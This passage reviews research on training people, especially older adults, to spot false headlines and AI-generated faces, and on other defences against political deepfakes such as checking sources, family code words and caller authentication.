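Short courses can make people better at judging headlines and recognising AI-made images. But some mostly make people more suspicious, and the benefits can fade within two weeks. There appears to be no published trial of deepfake training for older adults, so the best evidence about teaching them comes from a course on news headlines.

### A course for older adults

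During the 2020 election campaign, MediaWise, a nonprofit journalism organisation, ran a one-hour online course for older Americans. The course moved slowly, focused on Facebook and used presenters its audience would recognise, such as the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour. It taught lateral reading, which means leaving a page to check its claims against other sources.

*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (Moore and Hancock, 2022) compared 143 people who took a media literacy course with 238 who didn't. The groups' average ages were 67 and 64. Both groups judged six headlines at the start and six different ones at the end, half of them false each time. Accuracy rose from 64% to 85% among those who took the course, but only from 55% to 57% in the comparison group.

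Most of the improvement was on true headlines. Participants accepted 52% of these before the course and 88% afterwards, while their rejection of false headlines rose from 75% to 82%. The course made them less suspicious as well as more discerning. This matters because, as Moore and Hancock point out, stories that fact-checkers have found false make up only about 1% of the news people see, although some of the rest may still be misleading.

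Participants also reported looking up 4% of the headlines before the course and 71% afterwards, while the comparison group looked up almost none. But all 12 headlines came from stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had already investigated, so a search could lead straight to the answer. A search may find nothing about a deepfake posted an hour ago.

The biggest weakness is that participants chose to take the course. People who sign up for a course, finish it and complete two surveys are probably keener to learn than most. The comparison group came from a company that supplies survey participants, and its members may have had little reason to spend time on searches. Moore and Hancock tried to allow for this by showing the comparison group an advertisement for the course. The results were similar when they limited that group to the 80 people who said they would be interested, but expressing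 interest takes much less effort than finishing a course.

The final survey came straight after the course, so it doesn't show whether people would still check headlines a month later.

### Facebook's tips and the skills explanation

Lyons and colleagues have stronger evidence that teaching causes an improvement, because they assigned people at random. In late 2018, about half of 4,907 Americans read ten tips published by Facebook, such as looking closely at the web address and checking for other reports. The tips lowered the average rating of false headlines by 0.20 points on a four-point scale, and of mainstream headlines by only 0.05. Readers therefore became better at telling the two apart, but also slightly more doubtful of real news.

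Discernment improved by almost the same amount among people aged 60 and over as among under-30s, which is not what the skills explanation predicts. Lyons and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a quiz about spotting fake social media accounts worked no better for older adults.

This is only modest evidence against the skills explanation. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the oldest and youngest groups runs from about −0.15 to 0.16, so the data are consistent with an extra benefit for older people as large as the tips' average effect (0.13). A page of tips may also be too little for those who most need help. One tip is to search for a photograph to find out where it came from, but the page doesn't include instructions for doing so.

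Moore and Hancock's study included no younger people, so it can't settle the question. The two results are compatible, since older people can benefit from a course even if they didn't start out worse than everyone else.

### Teaching people to look for flaws

Most training on synthetic images teaches people to look for visible mistakes. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five brief lessons on 1,200 Americans. The most effective lesson combined written tips with example pictures, such as a man whose reflection holds a toothbrush in the wrong hand. People who had this lesson recognised 74% of deepfake images, compared with 61% for people who had no lesson. Written tips alone raised the figure to 69%. An explanation of how image generators work made no significant difference.

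Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, taught people to examine faces one region at a time and look for flaws in skin, glasses and earrings. Trained participants identified 79% of the synthetic faces, compared with 58% in the untrained group. But they judged only 63% of the real faces to be real, while the untrained group did so for 78%.

The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated by applying the formulas for d' and c to the average results of these studies and the MediaWise course. In each cell, the first number is for people without training and the second is for people who had just received it.

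| Training | Real or true items accepted | Fake or false items accepted | Discernment (d') | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaWise course on headlines | 52% → 88% | 25% → 18% | 0.7 → 2.1 | 0.3 → −0.1 |
| Geissler and colleagues' tips with pictures, first experiment | 84% → 80% | 39% → 26% | 1.3 → 1.5 | −0.4 → −0.1 |
| The same tips, second experiment | 83% → 83% | 32% → 19% | 1.4 → 1.8 | −0.2 → 0.0 |
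| Rehman and colleagues' face training | 78% → 63% | 42% → 21% | 1.0 → 1.1 | −0.3 → 0.2 |

Rehman and colleagues' training mostly made people more suspicious. Geissler and colleagues' tips improved discernment, but in the first experiment people caught most of the extra fakes because they had become more suspicious. Geissler and colleagues conclude that the tips didn't make people more sceptical of real photographs, but their statistical tests were inconclusive and don't rule out a fall in belief of up to nine percentage points in the first experiment.

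Including real photographs in the lesson may help. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a half-hour session for 32 US intelligence analysts that used seven real images and 50 synthetic ones. The instructor also warned them not to rely too much on any single clue. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts recognised more of the real images. But the group was small, and its members examine evidence professionally.

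The benefits may not last. In Geissler and colleagues' first experiment, people who had seen the tips with pictures no longer did significantly better than the untrained group after two weeks. In the second, which had 600 people, the trained group still did (78% against 69%). A campaign using such lessons would do better to run them shortly before voting starts, or to repeat them.

### Training based on overall impressions

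Some researchers have stopped teaching people to look for flaws, partly because the flaws keep changing. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that a software update or a different prompt can remove them.

*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) describes training based instead on people's general impressions of a face. AI-made faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, memorable and expressive, and the training drew attention to these six qualities. Dawel and colleagues report that all 45 participants improved and that average accuracy nearly doubled on faces they hadn't seen in training. A separate study ruled out practice at the test as the explanation.

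A Canadian team repeated the training with new participants. MacLaurin (2026), in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, reports that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" after less than an hour.

Another programme, DISCERN-AI, takes 15 to 20 minutes. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), it teaches people that a familiar-looking, well-proportioned face is more likely to be synthetic, and a memorable one more likely to be real. Untrained people tend to assume the opposite. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with 661 people. Participants did worse than chance without the training and did better with it. The improvement from a shortened version lasted at least 20 days. Tina Seabrooke, one of the lead researchers, said people became better at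 recognising both real and synthetic faces, so the training did more than increase suspicion.

Part of this success probably comes from correcting a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks well-proportioned faces are real will be wrong more often than right, and can improve a lot by reversing the rule. Both programmes used faces from the StyleGAN family, and there may be less to correct with other generators. In Kim and Kim's test with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, people were already right 85% of the time. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) says the researchers still need to find out whether their method works on other AI faces.

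Training programmes can also give conflicting advice. Rehman and colleagues taught that a lopsided face might be synthetic, whereas Dawel and colleagues treat symmetry as the warning sign. Geissler and colleagues listed glossy skin as a clue, but the advice in DISCERN-AI is to ignore smooth skin. Each piece of advice may work for particular image generators, but a voter doesn't know which generator made the picture.

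Those clues won't help people spot a good political deepfake. A synthetic stranger may look bland, but a good deepfake of Donald Trump is as distinctive and memorable as Trump himself. The title of one study describes the problem: *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*.

It is also unclear whether any of this training works for older people. Only two of the 95 people Rehman and colleagues trained were 65 or over, and 17.5% of Geissler and colleagues' participants were 55 or over. Washburn and colleagues call for training research to include ageing. Training based on overall impressions might suit older people who use small screens or have poor eyesight, since they wouldn't have to find tiny flaws. But they would have to distrust a feeling of familiarity, which Washburn and colleagues think older people rely on more.

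### Checking the source instead of the picture

Voters can check whether a video's claim is true without knowing whether the video is synthetic. An Irish voter who saw the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly's withdrawal could have looked at another broadcaster's website. This works equally well against deepfakes, cheap fakes and false leaflets, and won't become outdated as image generators improve.

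Looking for other reports works best for major news, because a presidential candidate's withdrawal would be on every news site within minutes. A fabricated video of a candidate for sheriff may get no coverage, so the absence of other reports shows little.

Kamali and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online to check false news could increase belief in it. One possible reason is that searching for a story's exact wording finds other pages that repeat it. It is safer to go directly to a news organisation the voter already knows.

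The state or local election office is the best source on when, where and how to vote. Voters who receive a suspicious message should get the office's telephone number from an official website or letter, not from the message. They shouldn't trust caller ID either, since the New Hampshire robocall displayed the number of a real Democratic official. A voter who phoned the town clerk could have learned that the robocall's message was false.

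An election office can't say whether a candidate really made an offensive remark. A denial on the candidate's website doesn't settle it either, because politicians sometimes deny things they did say. Voters have to rely on journalists who can trace the recording, which may take days. Until then, it's sensible not to share the recording.

Few people will check everything they see. Geissler and colleagues note that people have to spend time and effort searching for the origin of each suspicious image. A more realistic habit is to check messages that ask the recipient to do something, such as vote on a different day, send money or forward a video.

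Even this advice may not reach those who need it most. *Digital divide in information verification among young seniors* found that older people's education was more closely linked than their income to whether they verified information. A course that people must find and complete online may therefore attract those who already verify what they read.

Programmes that go to people's homes might reach those whom other training misses. *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*, a review of digital programmes, includes Project Wire Up in Singapore. The project taught people aged 55 and over from poorer backgrounds, typically for three months. The review reports a significant change in their digital literacy, but this doesn't show that they became harder to deceive.

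### Help from family and friends

Many older people already ask relatives for help with suspicious messages. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups in early 2025 with 37 residents aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. The participants discussed scams in which criminals use AI to imitate a family member in trouble.

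Some participants said they protected themselves by ignoring unknown callers, on a grandson's advice that "if it's that important, they'll leave a message". Others said they would hang up and call relatives directly. Many had agreed on a code word with their families. One woman received a call from someone who claimed to be her grandson. He hung up when she said she had three grandsons and asked which one he was.

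Each defence has a weakness. Participants who ignored unknown numbers had missed urgent medical notices. Calling a relative fails if nobody answers, and a code word helps only if the person is suspicious enough to ask for it.

These defences also work less well against political deepfakes. A voter can't ask the president for a code word, and a robocall can leave false instructions as a voicemail. The most useful defence is probably asking someone else before acting. A daughter can quickly find out whether a polling place has moved, even if her father doesn't use the internet. She may be less help with an unflattering video of a politician they both dislike, because she may want to believe it too.

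The focus groups show what people say they do, not whether it works. They also took place in one facility, where residents had neighbours nearby. Older people who live alone and have little contact with relatives may have nobody to ask.

The three-week diary study by Huang and colleagues also suggests that other people influence how viewers judge a video. Two combinations of strategies were common, and both included checking the source and considering whether others endorsed the video. One also involved looking for flaws in the video, and the other involved assessing its content.

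Relatives can help most before a deepfake appears. LaRubbio and colleagues note that family advice was useful because people received it in advance. For example, a grandson could write the election office's number beside the telephone in October. The researchers suggest that schools teach young people to start such conversations with relatives.

### Reducing partisan hostility

Lyons and colleagues think that reducing hostility between parties may improve what older people share more than training would, because partisanship may drive much of the sharing. For example, a programme might introduce Democrats and Republicans to likeable people from the other side. But nobody appears to have tested whether this makes older people share fewer falsehoods, and a short programme would have to counteract decades of party loyalty.

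Geissler and colleagues' results suggest that recognising a fake does not reliably stop people from sharing it. In their first experiment, untrained participants were willing to share about 15% of the images they had correctly identified as deepfakes. The tips with pictures reduced this to 6%, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later, and the second experiment found no significant reduction. The images were not chosen to suit each person's politics, so it might be even harder to discourage people from sharing partisan fakes.

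Lyons and colleagues also recommend increasing trust in reliable news, because older people tend to underrate it. The MediaWise course appears to have done this, at least briefly. Increasing this trust may be easier than getting committed partisans to like their opponents.

### Protections that require no effort from voters

Some protections, such as caller authentication, work even for people who have never heard of deepfakes. Under the STIR/SHAKEN system, the telephone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how confident the company is that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. Companies that then carry the call can use this signature to block or flag suspicious calls.

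The system depends on phone companies telling the truth. Lingo Telecom gave the New Hampshire robocalls the highest level of confidence although the caller ID was false, which led to its $1 million settlement. The signature can also get lost when a call passes through older telephone equipment, which may leave some landline users with less protection. And the system verifies only the caller's number, so someone with a legitimate number can still play a recording of a cloned voice.

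Another option is to stop advertisers from choosing an audience by age. Meta already restricts age targeting in American ads for housing, jobs and credit. A similar rule for political ads would have stopped the advertiser behind the fake Trump payment from selecting people over 65. It would place little burden on voters, and officials could enforce it without deciding whether a video was synthetic.

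But the advertiser could still have attracted older people by mentioning Medicare or by targeting interests common among them. Meta's software also shows ads to the people most likely to respond, which could produce an older audience without any age setting. A ban would make it harder for legitimate groups to tell older voters about pensions or about help getting to the polls. Platforms could instead review political ads aimed at over-65s before they run, which would preserve legitimate uses but cost more. Neither rule would affect television ads or posts from friends.

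### The objection to singling out older people

Campaigns that warn older people about deepfakes can seem patronising, especially since older adults judge political headlines at least as well as younger adults do. LaRubbio and colleagues say that older adults are not inherently more vulnerable to scams. A warning that treats age as the problem may put off capable people, or lead others to distrust their own judgement.

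Aiming training at older people may also make everyone else complacent. In Geissler and colleagues' first experiment, where the average age was 42, untrained participants missed nearly four in ten deepfake images. In Kim and Kim's portrait test, scores were already lower among people in their 40s, who may see themselves as the ones helping their parents.

There are still good reasons to adapt training for older people. They are more likely to use Facebook than other social media platforms, so examples from Facebook would be especially useful to them. Many would also benefit from larger type or a slower pace. Organisers can make these changes without suggesting that only older people need to learn, for example by offering the same lesson to everyone and also teaching it in libraries and by post. Moore and Hancock can't say whether the slower pace and familiar presenters made the MediaWise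 course more effective, because everyone who took it got both.
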